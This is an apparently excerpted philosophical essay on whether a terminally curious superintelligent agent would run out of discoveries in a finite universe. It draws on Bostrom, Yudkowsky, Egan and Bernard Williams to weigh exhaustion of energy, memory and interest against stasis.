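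Some fields turn messy almost at once. *ω* gives the example of antennas, where knowing why one design works helps very little with the next, and where NASA has had better results from automated trial and error than from trained engineers. Another of its examples is the even unimodular lattices, which are a special kind of regular arrangement of points. There is one in 8 dimensions, and there are two in 16 dimensions, 24 in 24 dimensions and more than a billion in 32 dimensions. Mathematicians know of no general structure among the 32-dimensional ones, so an agent might learn hardly anything from a complete catalogue of them.

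These examples are good evidence that individual fields stop yielding interesting discoveries, but an agent can change fields. The examples also can't show that a data set has no pattern, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every data set. Work that looks like stamp collecting may therefore involve patterns that nobody has found yet.

The count is also much less restrictive than it sounds. Goldbach's conjecture can be written as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which takes 50 characters, or 400 bits of plain text. The agent doesn't have enough energy to examine every message of that length. Most of those messages are nonsense, and the true and important ones may be few, but the counting argument doesn't determine how few.

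The agent also couldn't count on proving the interesting truths. No computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its shortest proof can be, so some short truths, perhaps including important ones, will always be out of reach. The agent might therefore be left with truths it could prove but finds dull, along with interesting ones it can't reach. It generally couldn't tell which of its open problems were out of reach, so it would have reason to keep trying.

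### Bostrom on interestingness

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks whether life could stay interesting in a civilization that had nearly all the technology physics allows. He distinguishes feeling bored from living in a boring world. People who could edit their own minds could stop feeling bored, but that would not make a boring world interesting. A superintelligence could presumably edit itself too, so it could always feel interested, but this would not settle whether anything left was worth its interest, a question Bostrom discusses at length.

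Variety is one thing that might make a world objectively interesting, but measuring it requires deciding which differences count. At the finest scale every arrangement of atoms is new, and at the coarsest there is just one universe. A universe filled with identical copies of a planet with thousands of cultures would be varied at the scale of each planet but monotonous as a whole. *New Book Summary*, a digest of Bostrom's book, adds that one person can contribute very little interest at the largest scale, but that this doesn't matter at smaller ones. A blogger at Bayesian Investor writes in *Book review* that Bostrom's discussion convinced him he was confused about which kind of interestingness he values.

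That confusion seems justified. Interestingness can be objective once someone has chosen a scale, just as information gain has a definite value once an agent has a list of possible worlds, but the physics doesn't determine which scale to use.

Discovery is another candidate, and whether it would run out depends almost entirely on how it is defined. In the loosest sense, a discovery is anything the agent didn't know before. Watching quantum randomness or counting to very high numbers would then supply discoveries for as long as the agent could run. A stricter sense requires that nobody has made the discovery before, or that it is significant, as when someone unifies two major fields of mathematics. The strictest sense that Bostrom considers counts only discoveries that are both the first of their kind and useful for some further goal. A civilization would have a fixed stock of those and would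 use them up. It is implausible that a worthwhile life requires such discoveries, since many people live well without making any. This sense also fits a terminally curious agent badly, because such an agent doesn't need its discoveries to be useful. Significance is the sense that matters most for the agent, and it is the one the counting argument applies to.

Why might the most significant discoveries come early? Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* quotes a passage in which Bostrom tells his students that his lectures will probably interest them less than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby who learns that hitting things makes different sounds, or that a ball still exists when it rolls under the sofa, is adding a great deal to a very small stock of knowledge. No later lesson changes as much of what the person knows. (Bostrom adds that adults may find compensation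 in thinking at a more sophisticated level.)

Bostrom makes a similar forecast for civilization as a whole. He expects objective interestingness to peak around the time people develop superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then fall below its level in the stagnant periods of human history, because the most important discoveries may be over by then. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book also titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom explores ideas in an open-ended way and hedges on several key questions.

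According to Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom also doesn't know whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust every possible work of art. He suggests that such a person could adjust their standards a little each time, learning to tell apart ever finer gradations. This would extend the supply, but if taken far enough, it would leave the agent enjoying the differences between 31 million misprinted copies of the same novel.

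### How often records fall

Great discoveries may become rarer for the same reason that sporting records do. Suppose an agent makes $n$ attempts at discovery, each attempt has some level of importance, and a great discovery is one that beats everything before it. If the attempts are independent and all draw from the same distribution, the first is automatically a record. The second has a chance of 1/2, because either of the two is equally likely to be the better one. The $k$th has a chance of $1/k$, for the same reason. The expected number of records is therefore

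$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}\approx\ln n+0.58.$$

A thousand attempts produce about 7.5 records on average. If the agent used all $10^{120}$ of its erasures, one per attempt, it could expect only about 277. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds about 2.3 records, so the agent would expect more records from its first thousand attempts than from all those between the billionth and the trillionth.

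New records never stop. After any number of attempts, there is a one-half chance that the same number of further attempts will include a new record. An agent that had made attempts at a steady pace for a billion years would have an even chance of setting a new record in the next billion.

The assumption that every attempt draws from the same distribution fails for a superintelligence, because a discoverer learns from earlier discoveries, builds better instruments and may improve its own mind. Suppose the agent's first attempt is an ordinary one, its second is as good as the best of two ordinary attempts, its third is as good as the best of three, and so on. A thousand attempts then produce 13 records instead of 7.5. If the number of ordinary attempts that each new attempt is worth doubles instead of going up by one, the latest attempt always accounts for just over half of all the ordinary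 attempts so far, so it has just over an even chance of being a record. A thousand attempts would then produce about 500 records.

That rate lasts only as long as the doubling continues. By the 400th attempt, the agent would have to match the best result that an unguided search could find with all the energy the agent can ever collect. Perhaps it could, since a good theory can replace an enormous number of trials. But if its skill levelled off, progress would become slow and logarithmic again.

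The number of records also doesn't determine their size. Suppose importance has a maximum and all values up to it are equally likely. After a thousand attempts, the best so far will on average be within about 0.1% of the maximum, and all later records together can add only the remaining difference. If instead importance has no maximum and each extra unit is half as likely as the last, each record beats the previous one by the same amount on average, no matter how late it comes. So the arithmetic of records supports Bostrom's view that great discoveries become rarer. The further claim that late ones are small requires a limit on how important a discovery can be, and nobody knows whether there is one.

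### Combining old ideas

A natural reply to Bostrom is that the number of possible ideas has no upper bound, because each new idea combines old ones and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Four hundred ideas make only 79,800 pairs, but about $2.6\times10^{120}$ groups, so an agent with 400 ideas could never try them all. Some processes, such as evolution, may also have no shortcut, so an agent would have to run them or simulate them in full to learn what they produce.

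This reply is right about the supply of new things, but Borges's library is also made of combinations. A combination teaches an agent something only if the parts do something together that it couldn't have predicted from the parts alone. A person who knows chess and boxing already has a fair idea of what chessboxing, a sport that alternates between the two, is like. Processes without shortcuts have the same problem, because an agent may have to run a program to learn its output, and the output may still look like random noise.

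The answer depends on what share of combinations is interesting. If one in every $10^{50}$ groups of ideas were interesting, 400 ideas would still yield more than $10^{70}$ interesting groups. But the share might shrink as the combinations get longer. Suppose exactly one binary string of each length is interesting. The supply is then infinite, but finding the interesting string of length $n$ by brute force means checking up to $2^n$ strings. An agent that used one erasure per check would make 398 interesting discoveries, one for each length up to 398 bits, and then lack the energy to search the next length.

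Human culture suggests that people are much better than brute force at finding interesting things. The essay *god mode is boring musings on interestingness* describes how metal split into thrash, death, black, doom and progressive metal, each partly a response to a style that had become too familiar. The musicians knew what listeners expected and looked for ways to break those expectations, rather than trying every combination of notes. An agent could keep doing this until it ran out of new styles, but half a century of heavy metal is little evidence of how long that would take.

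Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) state the gap between novelty and interest more formally in *Artificial Fun*. They imagine a table with a row for every possible mind and a column for every possible piece of information. An entry is "true" if that mind would enjoy turning that information into knowledge. The table has infinitely many columns, but a row might still contain only finitely many "true" entries, and they say they cannot prove that even the whole table contains infinitely many.

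They also point out that a mind can enjoy a familiar fact by reaching it in a new way. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and about 2,000 years later Euler found a different proof. This adds to the supply of interesting things, because an agent that had finished with a subject's theorems could go back for better proofs. But the counting argument still applies, because there are only finitely many short proofs too.

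Ziesche and Yampolskiy are nonetheless optimistic about enhanced minds. They argue that even if hard problems become trivial, there will still be new information to enjoy, as when a biologist using her usual methods finds a new species of beetle. This assumes that a mind would still enjoy such discoveries after making a million of them. They leave the question of which novelties a given mind would find fun to future research, and whether the agent would stay interested depends on the answer.

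### Rubik's Cubes and larger minds

A more intelligent agent might run out of interesting things sooner, because it would learn what each subject has to teach faster. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Complex Novelty*, a 2008 essay about whether very long-lived people would run out of worthwhile things to do. He calls the range of such activities "fun space". Solving a Rubik's Cube can teach a newcomer a lot, including the idea of an operator, a sequence of moves that changes a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, and parity, an odd-or-even property that makes some arrangements impossible. As a child, Yudkowsky spent months on a cube before he discovered that someone had taken it apart and reassembled it in a position that no moves could solve.

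Solving a second scrambled Rubik's Cube teaches less than solving the first, and solving one with four squares along each edge probably teaches nothing as basic as parity. One method solves all of an ordinary cube's roughly 43 quintillion positions. Learning, as he puts it, "uses up fun". A mind that generalizes better uses up fun sooner, because it recognizes more problems as versions of one it has already solved.

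Alexander worries about this in his *Book Review*, using sport as an example. If scientists fully understood genetics and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would be able to lift in two years, and there would be little point in watching. A baseball game would be harder to predict, but the remaining uncertainty might come mostly from noise, such as random gusts of air.

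Yudkowsky answers that greater intelligence also lets a mind understand subjects that a lesser mind could not. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but he would bet that no one can train a chimpanzee to solve a Rubik's Cube, let alone grasp parity. Problems are interesting when they are neither trivial nor hopeless for the mind facing them. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy, while others that were hopeless become merely very hard. For example, it is easier to invent group theory, the general mathematics of operations like the cube's turns, after solving a cube.

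He had made the same case in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), where he wrote that better generalizers tire sooner of any given problem, but not of problems in general. He guessed that fun space grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it. He also described how an old object can yield a new problem. Once you can solve the cube, you can have someone scramble it by a few turns and try to work out exactly which turns they made, which a general solution to the cube doesn't tell you.

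This second effect outweighs the first only if larger minds find lessons that are more than instances of what they already know. The best evidence that they do is the comparison between chimpanzees and people, but that is a single step. If Deutsch is right that humans can already understand anything understandable, that step may have been unique. On his view, a mind that can run any program gains only memory and speed by growing further. *Complex Novelty* attributes a similar view to the novelist Greg Egan and rejects it, though Yudkowsky puts off explaining why.

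He offers the Busy Beaver numbers as a hint that deep lessons never end. Each larger champion machine would show some behaviour that no one could predict from any summary of the earlier ones. He calls this suggestive but inconclusive. A commenter objected that solving one irrelevant mathematical problem after another is no better than turning table legs on a lathe. The counting argument also applies to the series. A machine with 28 states takes about 384 bits to specify, so an agent that ignored anything over 400 bits would lose interest at the 29th number. It would never get that far, because even the sixth would probably take a great deal of work to find.

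New lessons must also arrive faster than the agent learns them. Suppose a mind of size $N$ has $N^2$ lessons available, so growing by one unit adds about $2N$. If it learns $N$ lessons a year, each unit of growth provides about two years of learning, however large the mind gets. If it learns $N^2$ a year, each unit provides only about $2/N$ years. At $N^3$ a year, even unlimited growth would provide only a few years of learning in total. To keep learning, a fast learner would therefore have to grow ever faster or deliberately learn more slowly.

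Many copies of the agent wouldn't help much. The commenter who brought up table legs also noted that minds that could transfer insights directly would need each insight to be new to all of them. Once one linked copy had worked out the cube, the others would know the solution too and couldn't each have the pleasure of working it out, as a million separate people can.

### If the mind cannot keep growing

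In a universe with constant dark energy, minds have a maximum size because only a finite amount of matter and energy is available for memory. Yudkowsky says he doesn't think there is a maximum, and his argument relies on an endless supply of larger minds. Such a universe can't provide one, but a finite supply can still outlast the agent.

*Complex Novelty* differs from the counting argument on which truths are short. "The moves of a Rubik's Cube form a group" is a short statement for anyone who knows what a group is, but for anyone else it needs several lines of definitions first. Each time the agent learns a useful concept, some truths that were too long to interest it become short enough. Changing the language alters description lengths by at most a constant, but here the constant is the length of the agent's dictionary, which keeps growing. A limit of 400 bits then restricts how many truths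 can interest the agent at one time, but which truths those are can change as it learns.

A maximum size does limit this. If the dictionary and the new statement must fit into $n$ bits of memory, there are fewer than $2^n$ combinations of the two. Even a gigabyte allows far more combinations than the agent has the energy to examine. So if interest keeps pace with vocabulary, the memory limit makes the supply of interesting truths finite but still too large for the agent to exhaust.

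The result is different if interest grows slowly with size. Yudkowsky picks $N^2$ as a deliberately low rate and says it would still provide more fun than anyone could handle. If we measure $N$ in bits and count one lesson for each unit of $N^2$, a mind with $10^{60}$ bits of memory could learn $10^{120}$ lessons, about as many as the irreversible operations it could perform. At one bit per atom, that memory would need the atoms of roughly a thousand Suns, a small part of the matter within the agent's reach. Such a mind would run out of energy before it ran out of lessons. It couldn't remember every lesson at once, so it would have to discard old ones.

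If the number of lessons grew only in proportion to size, the same mind would have $10^{60}$ lessons to learn and enough energy to spend $10^{60}$ operations on each, so it might well finish. If the number grew as the logarithm of size, the mind would have about 200 lessons, and even a mind made from all the matter it could collect would have a few hundred. Yudkowsky gives no derivation of $N^2$, and the comparison with chimpanzees is too rough to distinguish $N^2$ from slower rates.

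## What stasis would be, and whether a curious agent would end in it

An agent that has run out of energy, of things to learn or of interest in learning them may still exist for a very long time. Stasis is a lasting condition in which nothing new of the relevant kind appears, whether or not activity continues. People use the word more loosely, and might mean any of four futures that a television can illustrate. The television could freeze on one frame, replay the same film in a loop, broadcast endless new episodes of a sitcom with the same plot every week, or broadcast good new programmes at longer and longer intervals. The first three are stasis, but the fourth isn't, because something new always comes eventually.

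### How each future comes about

An agent ends in a frozen state when it runs out of energy and so has no means to continue. It could also enter that state earlier by shutting itself down, if it had learned everything it wanted to know and had no other goals.

An agent needs a perfect reversible computer to repeat an exact cycle forever. Creative Nonfiction's *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe* points out that such a machine could repeat one computation without using energy, so an agent that had used up its energy could keep having its old thoughts. This is also exhaustion of means. Finney (2002), in a mailing-list post, wondered whether an agent in such a loop would really be alive.

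Avoiding a loop takes little extra memory. Each added bit doubles the number of possible states, so a closed, deterministic agent needs only one more bit each time its total steps double. Another mailing-list post, *Re: Life in an Open Universe*, concludes that memory must grow as the logarithm of the number of steps. An agent that had taken $2^{1000}$ steps would need about 1,000 bits, and one that had taken twice as many would need about 1,001.

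But an agent can avoid repeating itself without finding anything new, like the counter that adds one at every step. A commenter on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015) mentions the number 1.01001100011100001111…. Its digits never settle into a cycle, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict them all. An agent whose life resembled this number would still have energy, but it would have run out of things to learn or lost interest in them.

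Whether a busy life contains novelty depends on who is judging. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who count a video game as new if its pixels are a slightly different shade. To humans, they would seem to be playing the same game forever. Stricter aliens might watch one day of one human's life and see no need to watch anyone else. Bostrom's picture of a stagnant civilization, which Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, is a "living kaleidoscope" whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules. Bostrom calls its novelty inexhaustible at some levels. That can't be literally true in a finite memory, but the energy needed to display the patterns could easily run out before they had all appeared.

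An agent could keep making discoveries forever, even at an ever slower rate, only if there were always more to discover and it always had the means to discover it. With constant dark energy, its discoveries might become rarer for a long time, but its energy would eventually run out and leave it frozen. With weakening dark energy, Dyson's scheme might let it think forever, but it would also need a memory that kept growing. Dyson suggested an analog memory, which would store information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, measured ever more precisely. If Krauss and Starkman are right that the agent's memory must stay finite, an analog memory won't solve the problem, and the discoveries would eventually end, however slowly they came.

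### Stopping or slowing down

Suppose the agent still has energy but has few things left that it wants to know. If curiosity were its only goal and nothing remained to discover, it would have no reason to prefer running to shutting down. But it generally couldn't prove that nothing remained. Since it would have no other use for its energy, it might as well keep looking.

The agent could also ration its discoveries. This would postpone the last one without adding any, unless thinking took less energy later. If dark energy is constant, waiting stops helping once the background radiation has cooled to the temperature of the cosmological horizon.

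Rationing matters more to an agent whose appetite keeps growing. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky asks how long a mind could last if it demanded a life 2% better every year. He supposes that the value of its life grows as the cube of its size, so the mind must grow by about 0.7% a year, or tenfold every 350 years. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms, so even a mind that began as a single atom would use them all after 80 tenfold increases, or about 28,000 years. A mind content to add one atom a year wouldn't run out for $10^{80}$ years. Two agents in the same universe could therefore reach their limits at very different times, depending on how much growth they demand.

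### Forgetting and finding out again

The agent could also forget what it knows and discover it again. *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), also by Schwitzgebel, borrows an example from a Neil Gaiman story in which a man says that ornamental carp remember only about thirty seconds, so their pool always surprises them. Schwitzgebel argues that any immortal with a finite brain would also eventually forget almost everything, and could then enjoy it afresh.

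Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, recommends something similar for people. He argues that boredom depends on how repetitive a life seems to the person living it, rather than on how repetitive it is. If memories fade before experiences recur, even an infinite life never has to feel repetitive. He suggests keeping very similar experiences at least a few hundred years apart.

A less cheerful example comes from Schwitzgebel's replies to commenters. An acquaintance's mother, who had severe amnesia, kept begging to go to Las Vegas because she never got to go there anymore. Her son took her, and on the day they came home, she again begged to go, for the same reason.

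Greene's remedy would prevent boredom, but a terminally curious agent wants more than to avoid boredom. If it wants to know things, erasing an answer it already has would be a loss. If it values the act of finding out, a rediscovery counts in full, so it has a reason to erase the answer, much as a doctor who just enjoys curing people, unlike one who wants her patients to be healthy, has a reason to infect them.

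"Wanting to find things out for its own sake" could describe either agent, and human curiosity seems to contain some of both. Few mathematicians would choose to forget a proof so they could find it again, but plenty of readers wish they could read a favourite mystery for the first time again. Forgetting can therefore satisfy terminal curiosity that values the experience of discovery, but an agent that wants its knowledge to grow would regain only the feeling of discovering something.

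Some inquiries also require an agent to retain its progress. A commenter on *Goldfish Pool Immortality* gives the example of someone committed to counting to infinity who forgets every time they get to 30. An agent that wanted to know whether Antihydra halts would have the same trouble if it regularly forgot its partial results, and might begin the same proof a million times without finishing it.

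Erasing knowledge takes energy that the agent could have used on new questions. A reversible computer could avoid using that energy by running a discovery backward until the agent no longer knew the answer, then forward again. But an agent that kept doing this would be in an exact cycle, so the way to keep rediscovering things that uses the least energy is a form of stasis.

An agent that forgets only to make room in a full memory is better off, because it learns things it has never known. Eventually it may be unable to tell new discoveries from repeats, because a list of everything it had forgotten would also take up memory.

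### Peer's table legs

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* describes a mind that changes its interests instead. Peer lives as software, and a program called his "exoself" gives him a new passion at random intervals. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* quotes a passage in which Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He had previously studied the brain for 67 years, written more than 300 comic operas and proved several important new results in group theory. Each pursuit had absorbed him completely while it lasted.

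Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. The latest table leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky thinks Peer might as well have modified himself to enjoy noughts and crosses. He also takes the passage to imply that Peer has run out of more worthwhile things to do. A commenter replied that the exoself had just happened to pick woodwork after some harder subjects. The commenter's reading fits the passage better, since the passage says the timing is random and doesn't say Peer had run out of mathematics.

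A curious agent should judge each of Peer's changes of interest separately. When the exoself moved him from opera to group theory, he had plenty to learn and discovered new theorems. That change was a real remedy for exhaustion of interest, because he was already able to make these discoveries and lacked only the interest. When the exoself moved him to table legs, it made him satisfied with work from which he could learn almost nothing. He found both engrossing, so he couldn't tell from his feelings which changes had led to discoveries.

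(Another commenter defends the woodwork. On the 89,402nd leg, Peer might find something crawling in the wood and have to revise his whole theory of table legs. That would be a discovery, but he would have made it sooner by studying insects.)

A better exoself would choose subjects by how much Peer still had to learn about them. It could keep him discovering things until he had nothing left to learn, but after that it could only give him more activities like making table legs, which would teach him nothing new.

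A curious agent would use its present goals to judge whether to make itself love table legs. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alien offering you a pill that would make you obsessed with tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg to stay that way, but this gives you no reason to take it now. While the agent could still reach unknown things that interested it, a passion for table legs would be a distraction. Once it could no longer reach any, it would lose nothing by changing, but curiosity alone wouldn't give it a reason to change. It would need some other goal, such as wanting to feel content.

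### An agent that repeats itself by choice

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an agent that reaches stasis with almost all of its resources unused. It controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, the tastier the better. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it uses its first million years and one galaxy to try every plausible kind. When it expects almost no improvement from further experiments, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

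The plan is sensible for this agent because it uses a billionth of the agent's resources to improve what the agent does with the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the agent has no built-in penalty for boredom, and in another supplement to their book, *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they argue that an AI wouldn't feel boredom by default. The cheesecake eater would know that a human would find its life dull, but it wouldn't care.

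Its curiosity is entirely instrumental, so it would ignore a fascinating fact about dairy chemistry that couldn't improve the cake. Its stasis therefore can't show that a finite universe would exhaust a terminally curious agent.

If the agent also valued discovery for its own sake, it would keep some galaxies for research even after it had perfected the cheesecake. The number would depend on how much it valued a discovery compared with a slice of cheesecake. Yudkowsky makes a related point about people in *In Praise of Boredom*. He thinks humans evolved a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but now value a steady trickle of it for its own sake.

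### Whether stasis would be bad

The best-known argument that endless life would be bad comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who based it on a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that stops her ageing. At 342, she is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought her boredom came from having already had every kind of experience that could make sense to someone with her character.

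*Is Immortality Desirable?* (Pereira, 2020) explains the argument in terms of what Williams called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. For example, someone might want to live in order to run a particular company. She could exhaust this desire by getting the job, or by failing for a million years and losing interest. Williams thought an immortal would eventually exhaust all her desires in one of these ways. She could acquire new ones, but eventually all her projects would be ones she doesn't care about today, so she has no reason now to want that future.

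Getting the job resembles exhaustion of supply, and losing interest in the job resembles exhaustion of interest. Williams's worry about new desires seems weaker for a curious agent, because such an agent can change subjects many times and still want to find things out. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people needn't get bored with learning itself, even if they get bored with everything they learn about. Pereira mentions philosophers who think the desire for knowledge is inexhaustible. Even if it is, a finite universe can leave an agent unable to satisfy it.

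The philosopher John Martin Fischer replies to Williams that many pleasures are repeatable. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, quote a man who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. They give food, music, sex and prayer as other examples, and suggest that friendship and love could stay rewarding too. Bostrom makes the same point with tea. Your 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. (That is one more than the number of Peer's table legs, presumably on purpose.)

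Repeatable pleasures could make stasis pleasant for an agent that has them, but they wouldn't satisfy its curiosity. Curiosity seeks new information, and an agent that remembers an answer can't discover it again. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks an immortal would tire of art and mathematics. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin complain that he writes as if a painting could offer only new information. Their complaint is fair about paintings, but it doesn't apply to curiosity.

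They also suspect that pessimists picture life's projects as a large library with a fixed number of books, when people keep writing new ones. They concede that the picture may fit fundamental truths, such as a complete theory of physics, but add that people would still enjoy applying those truths. A curious agent would also enjoy applying them, as long as it couldn't predict the results.

Some philosophers worry instead that immortals would put everything off forever, because they could always do it later. A curious agent with a finite supply of energy would not have this problem, since each question it pursued would leave less energy for the others.

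Williams's argument depends on boredom being unpleasant, and a superintelligence might not feel boredom or could remove the feeling. The philosopher Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy immortality, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. An agent that could edit its own mind wouldn't have to bet, because it could give itself such a psychology. So stasis needn't be miserable for the agent, although it might still make the future less valuable.

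How much less depends partly on whether repetition adds anything. Perry (2004) says that endlessly repeating a finite set of experiences is stagnation and shouldn't count as true immortality. On that view, an agent in an exact cycle gains nothing after the first time round, but its earlier discoveries are worth as much as if it had stopped. If each repetition of a pleasure such as drinking a cup of tea has value, however, a pleasant cycle keeps adding to the total.

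Bostrom prefers to judge a future by its whole course rather than its final condition. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's advice to ask "What is the optimal trajectory?" rather than look for the optimal state. This seems the right way to judge a curious agent's future, because a trillion years of discovery doesn't become worthless when it ends. Stasis still matters, though, because a future with a trillion years of discovery is worse than one with two trillion, other things being equal.

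### Curious successors and human descendants

The limits on energy and memory would also apply to humanity's descendants. Yudkowsky's 28,000-year calculation was about enhanced humans. If the accessible universe can supply only so many discoveries, humans would have no more to make than an AI civilization would, though the AI civilization might make them sooner because it thinks faster.

Human descendants would have an advantage if they also valued things that don't run out. Suppose a share $d$ of a future's value comes from discovery and the rest from repeatable goods such as friendship. Discovery stops after a fraction $f$ of the future, while the other goods continue at the same rate. Compared with a future in which discovery never stopped, the share of value that remains is

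$$1-d(1-f).$$

The table shows this share for a civilization that values only discovery and for one that gets a fifth of its value from it.

| Share of value from discovery | Stasis after 1% of the future | Stasis after 50% | Stasis after 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 90% | 99.8% |

If stasis comes early, the civilization that values only discovery loses nearly everything, while the other loses about a fifth. If it comes late, their losses hardly differ. The formula doesn't include species, so AI successors that also valued friendship, art and everyday pleasures would do as well as humans with the same mix of values. Early exhaustion is therefore a reason not to rest the whole value of a future on discovery.

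The formula should measure the future by the number of operations the civilization performs, because the time after its energy runs out can't contain anything of value. If the agent is still making discoveries when its energy runs out, $f$ is 1 and discovery has lasted as long as everything else, including human friendships. An agent interested in mathematics might well reach $f = 1$. But suppose an agent cared only about the basic laws of nature, and found the last one after $10^{90}$ of its $10^{120}$ operations. It would have used only $10^{-30}$ of its future, and would have nothing it wanted to do with the rest.

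When discovery slows without stopping, the answer also depends on whether we value the number of discoveries or their frequency. In the simple model of record-breaking discoveries, $10^{120}$ attempts yield about 277 records, and half of them come in the first $10^{60}$ attempts. If we value the number, that tiny opening period is worth as much as everything after it. Someone who wanted every century to be exciting would consider almost the whole future close to stasis, even though it contained half of the records.

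A civilization can also make old knowledge new by creating minds that don't have it. Every child who solves a Rubik's Cube discovers something that others already knew, and nobody has to forget anything first. Human descendants could go on having children after their scientists had finished, for as long as they had the energy to raise them. AI successors could create minds that start out ignorant, but they would have to want to, because copying everything they knew into each new mind would be faster.
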